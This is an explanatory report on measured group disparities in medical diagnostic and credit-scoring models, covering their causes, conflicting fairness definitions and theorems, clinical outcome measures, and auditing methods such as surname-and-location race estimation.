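# Bias in medical and credit AI: measured disparities and the effects of correction methods

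## How diagnostic and credit models come to treat groups differently

Hospitals and lenders use predictive models to estimate what they cannot observe when they make a decision, such as whether a patient has pneumonia or whether an applicant will repay a loan. Developers build these models with machine learning. They collect many past examples, each pairing an input (such as an X-ray or a credit file) with a recorded outcome, called the label. A training program adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Hospitals and lenders then apply the finished model to new people.

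A diagnostic model can miss disease more often in women than in men, and a credit model can refuse reliable borrowers more often in one racial group than in another. A disparity is a measured difference between groups in error rates, approval rates, prices, or how closely predicted risk matches actual risk. A disparity alone does not prove wrongdoing. Some disparities come from faulty data and others from real differences in health or income, and telling which often requires knowledge from outside the data.

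### From an X-ray or an application to a decision

Suppose a patient with a cough has a chest X-ray in an emergency department. The model receives the image as a grid of brightness values and returns a score, the estimated probability of pneumonia, say 0.34. The score affects the patient's care only after someone sets a threshold for flagging X-rays. With a threshold of 0.30, the software flags the X-ray and the doctor orders further tests, but with a threshold of 0.40, the same patient may go home.

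Credit models work in a similar way. The model takes the applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns an estimated probability of default, meaning failure to repay. If the estimate is 8% and the lender refuses anyone above 10%, the applicant gets the loan. Many commercial credit scores instead give safer borrowers higher numbers, but the logic is the same.

A diagnosis or a credit decision can be wrong in two ways. In medicine, the patient bears most of the harm from both kinds of error. A missed pneumonia goes untreated, while a false alarm leads to unnecessary worry and scans, which someone has to pay for. In credit, the harm is divided differently. A default costs the lender money and damages the borrower's record. When a lender refuses someone who would have repaid, the applicant goes without the house or car, while the lender loses only a profit it never sees. Lenders therefore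 notice bad loans much more readily than wrongful refusals.

A confusion table sorts people by whether they are actually a "case" and whether the model flags them as one. Here, a case in medicine is someone with the disease and a case in credit is someone who defaults, so being flagged means something unwelcome in both fields.

| | Score at or above the threshold: flagged | Score below the threshold: not flagged |
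|---|---|---|
| **Case** (has the disease; would default) | True positive: disease found; bad loan refused | False negative: disease missed; loan made and not repaid |
| **Non-case** (healthy; would repay) | False positive: unneeded work-up; good borrower refused | True negative: healthy patient left alone; good loan made |

The false negative rate is the share of true cases that the model misses. In diagnosis it is also called the underdiagnosis rate, because the missed cases are sick patients whom the model labels healthy. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the model flags. In credit this is the wrongful refusal rate, the share of applicants refused among those who would have repaid. Papers differ on which outcome they count as positive. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), for instance, counts a good credit risk as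 the positive outcome, so wrongful refusals are false negatives in that paper.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to read X-rays from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia. At one threshold, the model flags 80 of the sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so its false negative rate is 20% and its false positive rate is 10%. If the hospital lowers the threshold, the same model flags 92 of the sick and 225 of the healthy, which reduces the false negative rate to 8% but raises the false positive rate to 25%. An overall rate can also hide differences between groups. If the model missed 6 of 60 sick men and 14 of 40 sick women at the original threshold, its false negative rate would be 10% for men and 35% for women.

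To measure a model's quality independently of the threshold, researchers usually use the AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every case outranks every non-case. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on their values. If women's scores ran 0.1 lower than those of equally ill men, the AUC within each sex could be identical even though a shared threshold missed many more women than men.

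### Six causes of a disparity

Label bias occurs when the recorded outcome a model learns to predict misstates the real outcome by different amounts in different groups. Training the model to predict the record more accurately reproduces the bias more closely. A well-known algorithm used patients' health costs as a stand-in for their medical needs, and it understated the needs of Black patients because the health system had spent less on them. Developers correct label bias by changing what the model predicts or by relabelling the examples. Finding it is harder. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) points out that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone, because it exists only relative to the outcome one cares about.

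A model may treat a group differently because its training data contains too few examples from that group. Training optimizes accuracy across all the examples supplied, so a small group has little influence on the result. Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) adds that this can happen even when the sample accurately reflects the population, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of the data. Developers can correct for this by collecting more examples from the group or giving more weight to those they have. Equal numbers of examples are not always enough. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) distinguishes a group that developers have merely undersampled from one that is more varied and therefore needs extra examples.

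There is evidence that incorrect labels in training data do more damage than underrepresentation, which receives much of the public attention. When Ceccon and colleagues removed every woman from a training set of chest X-rays, the gap between men and women in the share of disease found rose from 1 to 6 percentage points. When they kept the women but relabelled a fifth of those with disease as healthy, the gap reached 9 points. In six of their eight comparisons, across medical and other data, leaving out a disadvantaged group did not significantly widen the gap. They introduced these faults deliberately, so the results show how much harm each can do but not how common each is in practice.

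A model may predict less well for one group because its inputs carry less information about that group's members, even when the labels are right and the examples plentiful. A credit file with one card and no mortgage, for example, is weak evidence of whether someone will repay a loan. Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021) describes such thin files as the main reason that scores predict less well for minority and low-income borrowers. Borrowers with thin files get similar scores whether or not they would repay, so no threshold separates them well. A correction has to change the inputs, for example by adding records that give more information about these applicants.

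*Outcomes are known only for people who were approved or tested.* A lender learns whether a borrower repays only after making the loan, and a biopsy result exists only if a doctor ordered a biopsy. If past decisions were stricter toward one group, or if its members had less access to a clinic, the training data contain a distorted sample of that group. Ordinary checks do not reveal the problem. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) requires lenders to review their scoring systems periodically. It suggests checking the delinquency rate in each score band as one method, but refused applicants have no delinquency rate. The remedy is again to change the training data. A lender can approve some applicants with low scores and see who repays, or estimate the missing outcomes from refused applicants' other loans.

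Models can treat groups differently when they use features that reveal group membership as shortcuts. If one hospital in the training data treats mostly men and also sees more severe disease, a model can raise its accuracy by treating signs of male anatomy in an X-ray as signs of illness. Where that association does not hold, the model produces false alarms in men and misses disease in women. Developers can remove the revealing features from the inputs or change the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise, so that it penalises reliance on them.

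A model can treat groups differently when their real risks differ and its inputs do not capture the difference. For example, two groups of equal size may have identical recorded inputs but default risks of 6% and 10%. A model that cannot tell them apart gives everyone 8%, so a lender with a threshold of 7% refuses both groups, even though the first group's risk is below the threshold. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that a missing variable generally enlarges a disparity that has another source, here the difference in risk, rather than creating one by itself. The correction is to add the variable that explains the difference or, where the law allows it, group membership itself.

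It is difficult to tell these causes apart using the data alone. If skin cancer is more common among white patients in a dataset, the disease may really be more common among them, or other patients may have had trouble seeing a dermatologist. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) give pairs of medical examples in which a fair and an unfair pattern look identical in the records but need to be handled in opposite ways. Preventing a model from using age makes sense if age is a proxy for some accident of record-keeping, but it worsens predictions for Alzheimer's disease, where age is a real risk factor. They therefore argue that every correction method and every measure of bias relies on assumptions about how the data came about.

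Whatever the cause of a disparity, setting different thresholds for different groups or choosing among several finished models of similar accuracy can also change how the remaining errors fall on different people. Neither method corrects bad labels or adds information to thin credit files.

### Why leaving out race or sex is not enough

Withholding race and sex from a model, which computer scientists call "fairness through unawareness", often fails to stop it from treating groups differently because other inputs carry the same information. A feature that correlates with a protected attribute is called a proxy. First names, for example, correlate with sex, and ZIP codes correlate with race in many American cities. Several weak proxies can together predict a protected attribute well.

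Some medical images contain enough information for a model to infer a patient's sex or race. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained models to predict a patient's group from images alone. From chest X-rays, the models separated men from women with an AUC of at least 0.98, and white from non-white patients with an AUC of about 0.94 to 0.95. From photographs of the retina, they could barely tell the sexes apart, with an AUC of 0.64. Deleting the "sex" field therefore removes almost none of the information about sex from a chest X-ray dataset, though it removes more from a retinal one.

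Jones and Glocker also show how a hidden attribute does its damage. Write x for the image, y for the recorded disease and a for the patient's group. By the laws of probability,

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x),

where the sum runs over the groups. The prediction for an image is an average of the predictions that would suit each group, weighted by how likely the image makes membership of that group. Imagine a shadow on the lung that means pneumonia 60% of the time in both sexes, though doctors have recorded it as pneumonia only 40% of the time in women. If a woman's X-ray reveals her sex with 98% certainty, the model's estimate is 0.98 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.60, or about 0.40. If the image gave no hint of sex and the data held equal numbers of men and women with this shadow, the estimate would be 0.50. With a threshold of 0.45, the woman whose image identifies her goes home and the other gets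 treatment. Neither model had sex as an input.

Experiments support this reasoning. When Jones and Glocker mislabelled a quarter of the positive cases in one group, they found no significant loss of accuracy in datasets where group membership was hard to predict from the images (an AUC below 0.9). Where it was easy to predict, the mislabelled group generally lost more accuracy. Ceccon and colleagues found that bad labels combined with strong proxies for the group were also harmful in tables of personal data, and that weakening the proxies reduced the effect of the bad labels.

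Removing group membership and all its proxies from a model would still leave some causes of unequal treatment in place. The model would still predict health costs when the hospital wanted to predict health needs, and some loan applicants would still have thin credit files. Where groups really differ in risk, removing this information is itself the problem, as in the example of the 6% and 10% borrowers.

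### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deciding by a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, as when a lender subtracts points from an applicant's score because she is a woman. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms a protected group without sufficient justification. A lender whose score omits sex but who refuses women more often may face a disparate-impact claim if the relevant law allows such claims and the lender cannot show a legitimate reason for the rule.

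Whether a lender can face a disparate-impact claim now depends on the type of loan. The CFPB's rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal statute against discrimination in lending, does not cover disparate impact. A neutral criterion now violates the act only if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to favour or disfavour a group. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under it in 2015, so the change mostly affects credit cards, car loans and personal loans, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains. State laws that recognise disparate impact remain in force.

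The rules may change again. The federal housing department has proposed withdrawing its disparate-impact regulations and leaving the question to the courts (HUD, 2026). Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community lenders and developers sued on 29 October 2026 to stop the CFPB's changes.

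The ban on disparate treatment still limits what a lender can do about a disparity. The CFPB permits no protected characteristic as a variable in a credit score except age, which a statistically sound scoring system may use as long as it does not count against elderly applicants. A US lender that found its model overstated women's credit risk therefore could not correct the error by adding sex as an input.

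## Fairness definitions and why they conflict

Definitions of fairness differ in what they compare across groups. Some compare how often a model flags members of each group, some compare its errors, and others check whether a score means the same thing in every group. When a disease or default is more common in one group than in another, a model generally cannot meet all of these definitions at once, so whether it passes an audit can depend on which definition the auditor chooses.

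In the formulas below, A is a person's group and S is the score. Y = 1 marks a case (disease or default), and D = 1 means the model flags the person. The vertical bar means "among", so P(D = 1 | Y = 1) is the share of cases that the model flags.

### What each definition requires

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

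Demographic parity requires a diagnostic model to send equal shares of men and women for further tests, and a lender to refuse equal shares of Black and white applicants. It ignores Y, the actual outcome, such as who is ill or who would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a lender could comply by approving reliable applicants from one group and unreliable ones from the other, as long as the percentages matched. Where default rates differ between groups, even a model that predicted every default correctly would violate it. Ignoring Y helps when the recorded outcomes are themselves suspect. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, suggest that a measure of this kind might have revealed the bias of the health-cost algorithm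 earlier.

The adverse impact ratio turns the same comparison into a fraction:

adverse impact ratio = favourable-decision rate in group a / favourable-decision rate in the reference group

A lender that approves 45% of one group and 60% of the reference group has an approval ratio of 0.75. A hospital can calculate the same ratio for referrals to a specialist. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, which comes from US employment regulation, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* stresses that this is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it flags some practices that need no further scrutiny while missing others that do. The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 95% of another, the approval ratio is 0.97, well above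 0.8, but the lender refuses 5% of the second group and 2% of the first, or two and a half times as many.

Hardt and his co-authors proposed equal opportunity as an alternative. It compares only people who need the diagnosis or merit the loan. For a diagnosis, it requires equal false negative rates:

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

For a loan, where the people who merit approval are those who would repay, it requires equal wrongful refusal rates:

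P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

A diagnostic model can satisfy equal opportunity while giving healthy members of one group far more false alarms. In lending, equal opportunity doesn't limit how much the number of bad loans can differ between groups.

Equalized odds requires both error rates to match across groups. A diagnostic model must miss disease equally often in sick women and sick men, and raise false alarms equally often in healthy women and healthy men. A lender must refuse the same share of each group's good borrowers and approve the same share of its future defaulters. A perfect model always satisfies this definition, which is one of its advantages over demographic parity. But a model that misses 40% of disease in every group can satisfy it too. A developer could even comply by levelling down, or making results worse for the better-served group without helping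 the other.

Error-rate definitions also depend on both the score and the cut-off. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, note that a credit model can look more or less fair when the lender moves its cut-off, even though the scores stay the same. The wrongful refusal rate is also hard to measure because lenders do not see whether refused applicants would have repaid.

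Calibration within groups concerns the scores themselves:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

Among women with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% should have the disease, and the same should hold for men. Likewise, among loan applicants with a predicted default risk of 10%, about 10% of each group should default. Otherwise, whoever uses the score has a reason to interpret it differently depending on the person's group.

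Calibrated scores may not distinguish high-risk from low-risk people within a group. For example, a model that gave every member of a group the group's average risk would be perfectly calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe how a bank could exploit this. Suppose it scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can use them to refuse reliable minority applicants who live in riskier areas. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying credit by neighbourhood.

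Worst-group performance looks at the group for which the model does worst. In diagnosis, one version is the lowest share of disease found in any group:

min over groups a of P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a)

For a lender, the equivalent is the highest wrongful refusal rate in any group. The measure depends only on the worst-off group, so a model that finds 80% of disease in every group scores the same as one that finds 80% in one group and 99% in the others. Matos and colleagues connect the idea with the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society makes its worst-off members as well off as possible. They advise caution because a very small group can determine the score by chance, and optimising for the measure can still lead to levelling down.

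### Why the definitions conflict

The conflict first drew wide attention in criminal justice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined 6,150 defendants from one Florida county and found that both claims held. In these data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates were so far apart, equally reliable labels had to produce unequal error rates.

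The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are true cases. Predictive parity means that PPV is equal across groups. Suppose a group has N people, and a share p of them, called the prevalence, are cases.

1. The group contains pN cases, and the model flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. These are the true positives.
2. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. With a PPV of 80%, that is one false alarm for every four correct flags.
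3. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. The group has (1 − p)N non-cases. Dividing the false positives by this number gives the false positive rate (FPR):

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ unless the model produces no false positives.

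Suppose a hospital uses a model to test two groups of 1,000 patients each. In both groups, the model misses 20% of the sick patients, and 80% of the patients it flags are sick.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 200 | 100 |
| Sick patients flagged (FNR 20%) | 160 | 80 |
| All patients flagged (PPV 80%) | 200 | 100 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Healthy patients in total | 800 | 900 |
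| False positive rate | 5% | 2.2% |

A healthy patient in group 1 is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as one in the other group. The same figures can describe loans if "sick" is replaced with "would default". The lender then refuses 5% of the applicants who would repay in group 1 and 2.2% in the other group.

The hospital can remove this difference in false positive rates only by creating another difference. If it raises group 2's false positive rate to 5% and still misses 20% of the sick, it flags 45 healthy patients along with 80 sick ones. A flagged patient in group 2 then has a 64% chance of being sick, compared with 80% in group 1. Keeping the PPV at 80% with 45 healthy patients flagged would require flagging 180 sick patients, but group 2 has only 100. The hospital could instead lower group 1's false positive rate to 2.2% and keep its PPV at 80%, but the model would then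 miss about 129 of the group's 200 sick patients, up from 40.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Non-cases receive the same average score in both groups.
- Cases receive the same average score in both groups.

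Their theorem states that a model can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates, meaning that cases are equally common in both. With perfect prediction, every case scores 1 and every non-case scores 0. With equal base rates, a model can meet the conditions by giving everyone the same score, though a doctor would learn nothing about individual patients from it. A more informative model may violate the conditions even when base rates are equal.

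The proof takes only a few lines. In a calibrated model, the scores in a group add up to the number of cases in it, so the average score equals the prevalence p. Let x be the average score among non-cases and y the average among cases. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

In the hospital example, p/(1 − p) is 0.25 in group 1 and 0.11 in group 2. If sick patients average 0.60 in both groups, healthy patients must average 0.10 in group 1 and 0.044 in group 2. The two averages for healthy patients are equal only when prediction is perfect (y = 1 and x = 0).

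Kleinberg and his co-authors also show that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The result holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to doctors and loan officers who estimate risks themselves. Demographic parity conflicts with calibration when base rates differ, because calibrated scores must then have different averages in the two groups.

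A model can satisfy equalized odds without being calibrated. Hardt and colleagues give a method for adjusting an existing model's decisions to meet the equalized odds criterion.

### The dispute over error rates

The theorems do not show which definition a hospital or lender should give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. Most of the debate since has been about whether error rates should be equal.

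One argument for equalizing error rates is that the group with the higher rate bears more of the harm. Chouldechova shows this for a simple sentencing policy in which everyone the model flags gets a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences equals the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms in medicine. If each false alarm costs a patient $500 in needless tests, healthy people in group 1 of the hospital example lose $25 on average, and those in group 2 lose $11. Hardt and his co-authors also argue that if a lender must equalize its error rates, poor predictions for one group cost it money, which gives it a reason to collect better data about that group.

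Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that error rates are a poor guide because they depend on how risk is distributed within each group. Their starting point is the best decision for one person. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, each compared with making the right decision. Flagging someone is worthwhile when their risk is at least

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

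If missing a disease is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a patient is a 10% risk. If these harms are the same for everyone, so is the threshold. But a single threshold generally produces different error rates in groups with different risks, even when every individual risk estimate is exactly right. This problem is known as inframarginality. Equalizing the error rates then means flagging some people below the threshold or passing over some above it.

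In lung cancer screening, for example, this can harm the people it is meant to help. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, applied a standard risk calculator to data from a large US screening trial. The recommended threshold for a scan is a 2% risk, where they take the expected benefits to equal the drawbacks. The last two columns of the table give the thresholds that would equalize, across groups, either the share of people screened or the share of cancers missed.

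| Group | Share screened at 2% | Cancers missed at 2% | Threshold for equal screening rates | Threshold for equal false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 13% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | 10% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Asian | 35% | 28% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 44% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Either policy closes a measured gap between groups but leaves some of their members worse off. A Black patient with a 2.2% risk loses a scan that would probably have been worthwhile, and an Asian or Hispanic patient with a 1.5% risk gets one whose expected harms, including complications from unnecessary biopsies, exceed its benefits.

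*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the critique, goes further. It concludes that common fairness definitions typically lead to strongly Pareto dominated policies, meaning that another available policy does better on every goal under consideration.

One reply is that this argument takes the risk estimates for granted. Faulty labels or uninformative inputs can make the scores wrong for one group, and a common threshold then carries those errors into decisions about patients. The calculator's 44% false negative rate for Hispanic patients might reflect their lower measured risk, or the calculator might leave out something that matters for them. We cannot tell which from the error rate alone. Hellman (2020) takes this middle position in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. She argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe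 about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns what to do. She does not consider a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives unfair in itself, but she thinks it is a good reason to suspect biased data or an earlier injustice that the model is making worse.

Hellman's preferred remedy is a more accurate model, and the formula for the false positive rate supports this choice. If the PPV in the hospital example rose from 80% to 95% in both groups and the false negative rates stayed at 20%, the false positive rates would fall to about 1.1% and 0.5%. The gap would shrink from 2.8 percentage points to 0.6 without harming anyone.

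Another reply is that a lender's threshold reflects its own profits, not the harm a wrongful refusal does to the applicant. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of fairness share this focus on profit because they treat bias as a departure from profit maximization. Kasy would instead measure how automated decisions change people's welfare, between groups and within them. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, also start from welfare and find conditions under which equal error rates amount to "envy freeness", meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's treatment.

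Corbett-Davies and Goel accept several exceptions to a single threshold. The harms of a decision may differ between groups, a lender may have too little capital for every qualified borrower, and different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. Their case for a single threshold is therefore strongest for decisions like cancer screening, where the patient bears most of the harm and benefit and there are enough scans for everyone who qualifies. It is weaker for loans, where the lender chooses the threshold and the applicant bears much of the harm.

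### From error rates to patient outcomes

Coots and colleagues would judge a medical model by what its recommendations do for patients. One way to do this is to calculate its net benefit in each group, which credits the model for the cases it finds and deducts something for false alarms:

net benefit = (1 − FNR) × p − FPR × (1 − p) × w

The weight w is t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. At a 10% threshold, a false alarm counts one-ninth as much as a case found. Net benefit in the hospital example is then about 0.156 in group 1 and 0.078 in group 2, equivalent to finding 156 and 78 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Group 2 benefits less mainly because fewer of its members are ill, so equal net benefit would be the wrong target. The measure is more useful for comparing two models within the same group.

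A revision of the clinical calculator UTICalc suggests that equal error rates do not guarantee equal outcomes. UTICalc helps doctors decide whether a feverish young child needs a catheter to collect urine for an infection test. Its developers removed race as an input and added the child's history of infection and the duration of the fever. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, found that the new version was significantly closer to equal opportunity between Black and other children. With the new version, 27 of 112 Black children gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one, while 8 of 180 other children gained one and 35 lost one.

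Anderson and his co-authors then estimated the outcomes of these decisions, valuing them by what patients or insurers would pay. Average outcomes were almost identical under the two versions. The gap between the groups fell from 0.015 to 0.007 on a scale where the average was 0.95, but the change was not statistically significant. With fewer than 300 children, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Medical bills are also a rough measure of what a child goes through.

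Few fairness measures take such consequences into account. In *The Lancet Digital Health*, Matos and his co-authors reviewed research from 2014 to 2024 on fairness in models that predict health outcomes. They screened 820 records and found 63 metrics in 42 publications. Researchers had designed only 19 of them for health care, and only one, net benefit by subgroup, measured clinical usefulness. More than half depended on a decision threshold, which researchers often choose without a clinical reason. Many had received little or no testing in medical settings.

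The reviewers recommend comparing AUCs across groups, but only alongside a check of calibration. They also recommend net benefit by subgroup where there is a clear clinical rationale. They advise against equalized odds as a single metric, despite its popularity, because there is no agreed way to combine the two error rates into one number, and they would rather see the two reported separately. They also question whether equality should be the aim, and favour a minimum acceptable standard of performance for every group. An AUC gap of 0.90 against 0.80 may have quite different clinical implications from an equal gap of 0.70 against 0.60. Published comparisons rarely include confidence intervals, so readers often cannot tell whether a gap in a small group is more than chance.

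Studies rarely consider calibration. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024), another review, counted 184 studies that compared performance measures such as accuracy or error rates between groups, but only 9 that considered calibration. Many prominent models have no published fairness assessment. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) examined 45 high-impact articles on predicting cardiovascular disease and COVID-19, collected in November 2023, and none evaluated a fairness metric.

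## Auditing a model when group membership or true outcomes are missing

To compare a model's errors between groups, an auditor needs to know each person's group and true outcome, such as disease or loan default. Lenders often know neither the group nor the outcome. Hospitals usually record sex and age, but they learn who has a disease only among the patients they test. Even with complete records, a small group may contain too few cases of disease or default for a reliable comparison.

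### Estimating race from names and addresses

US mortgage lenders must record applicants' race, but federal rules generally forbid other lenders to ask about it. The same rules forbid them to discriminate by race, which leaves regulators trying to enforce a ban without the data that would reveal a breach. Regulators and lenders therefore estimate race. Their standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on surnames with census figures on neighbourhoods:

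P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The auditor multiplies the two terms for each race and then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 0.02% of all Black Americans and 0.005% of all white Americans. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.40 × 0.0002 = 0.00008 for Black and 0.60 × 0.00005 = 0.00003 for white. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 0.00008 / (0.00008 + 0.00003), or about 73%.

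The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated. That is not quite true, since relatives who share a surname often live near each other. A larger problem is that using the probabilities to measure a disparity can exaggerate it. Critics raised this objection when the CFPB relied on BISG in a 2013 case against the car lender Ally Bank, which ended in a $98 million fine. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows when the method exaggerates disparities.

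An auditor can label each applicant, such as "Black" for anyone with more than a 50% probability of being Black, and compare approval rates between the labelled groups. Alternatively, the auditor can count people fractionally, so that someone with a 73% probability of being Black and a 27% probability of being white counts as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one. In an example from Chen and his co-authors, a high-income neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a low-income neighbourhood has 30 from group A and 70 from group B. A lender approves everyone in the first neighbourhood and refuses everyone in the second. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. Labelling people by their neighbourhood's majority puts every approved applicant in group A and every refused one in group B, so the measured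 gap is 100 points. Fractional counting gives the correct answer here because the lender treats people in the same neighbourhood alike, whatever their group.

A hypothetical lender favours group A within each neighbourhood. In the high-income neighbourhood, it approves 56 of the 70 applicants from group A and 18 of the 30 from group B. In the low-income neighbourhood, it approves 12 of the 30 applicants from group A and 14 of the 70 from group B.

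| | True gap | Gap with definite labels | Gap with fractional counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender that decides by neighbourhood alone | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Lender that also favours group A among neighbours | 36 points | 48 points | 19 points |

Fractional counting divides each neighbourhood's approvals among demographic groups in proportion to their shares of its population. It therefore hides favouritism between groups within a neighbourhood, which a discrimination audit most needs to find.

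Chen and colleagues compared two ways of using estimated race on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which also include self-reported race. The public records omit names, so the estimates used location alone. Assigning each applicant to a single race overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while counting each applicant partly in each race, in proportion to the estimated probabilities, understated them. Raising the probability required to assign a race from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and left 63% of applicants unassigned, up from 6.5%.

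Surnames add less information about Black Americans than about Hispanic or Asian Americans, because Black and white Americans share many surnames. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, studied small businesses that applied for loans through the online marketplace Lendio. They classified about 12,000 owners as Black or not from LinkedIn photographs, using an image model and human checks. Black owners' approval rate was 2.3 percentage points lower than other owners' under this classification, but the estimated gap was only 1.3 points with BISG, which infers race from surname and location. Photographs are also a proxy, but in separate data on government pandemic loans they agreed with self-reported race much better than BISG did, with a correlation of 0.87 against 0.52.

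Greenwald and colleagues suggest that lenders respond to the way regulators measure them. A lender can narrow its BISG gap by approving white applicants who have high estimated probabilities of being Black, without approving any more Black applicants. Their data fit this account, but misclassification alone would also shrink the gap. If an insurer charges Black customers $100 more than white customers, and 80% of the customers labelled Black and 5% of those labelled white are actually Black, the labelled groups differ by only 0.80 × $100 − 0.05 × $100 = $75. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) derives the general form of this result for regression, which auditors use to compare prices after allowing for other factors. It also covers car insurance premiums in North Carolina, where errors in estimated race varied with a neighbourhood's income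 and racial mix. Such errors can either enlarge or shrink a measured gap.

In a chapter of *Race, Ethnicity, and Economic Statistics for the 21st Century* (Akee, Katz and Loewenstein, 2026), Lu, Wan and colleagues found that uncertainty in the probabilities from Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) usually adds little to the margin of error of a disparity estimate. They conclude that BISG's main fault is probably systematic error, which the margin of error does not include. A larger sample does little to reduce this error, so an auditor can report a narrow margin of error around a wrong estimate.

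One response is to report the full range of gaps consistent with the data. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that proxies alone generally cannot determine the exact size of a disparity, and develops ways to calculate the possible range. For the lender that favours group A, an auditor who knows only each neighbourhood's make-up and its number of approvals (74 and 26) can establish only that the gap is between 92 points in favour of A and 12 points in favour of B. Reporting that range is honest but of little use to a regulator, because it doesn't show which group the lender favours.

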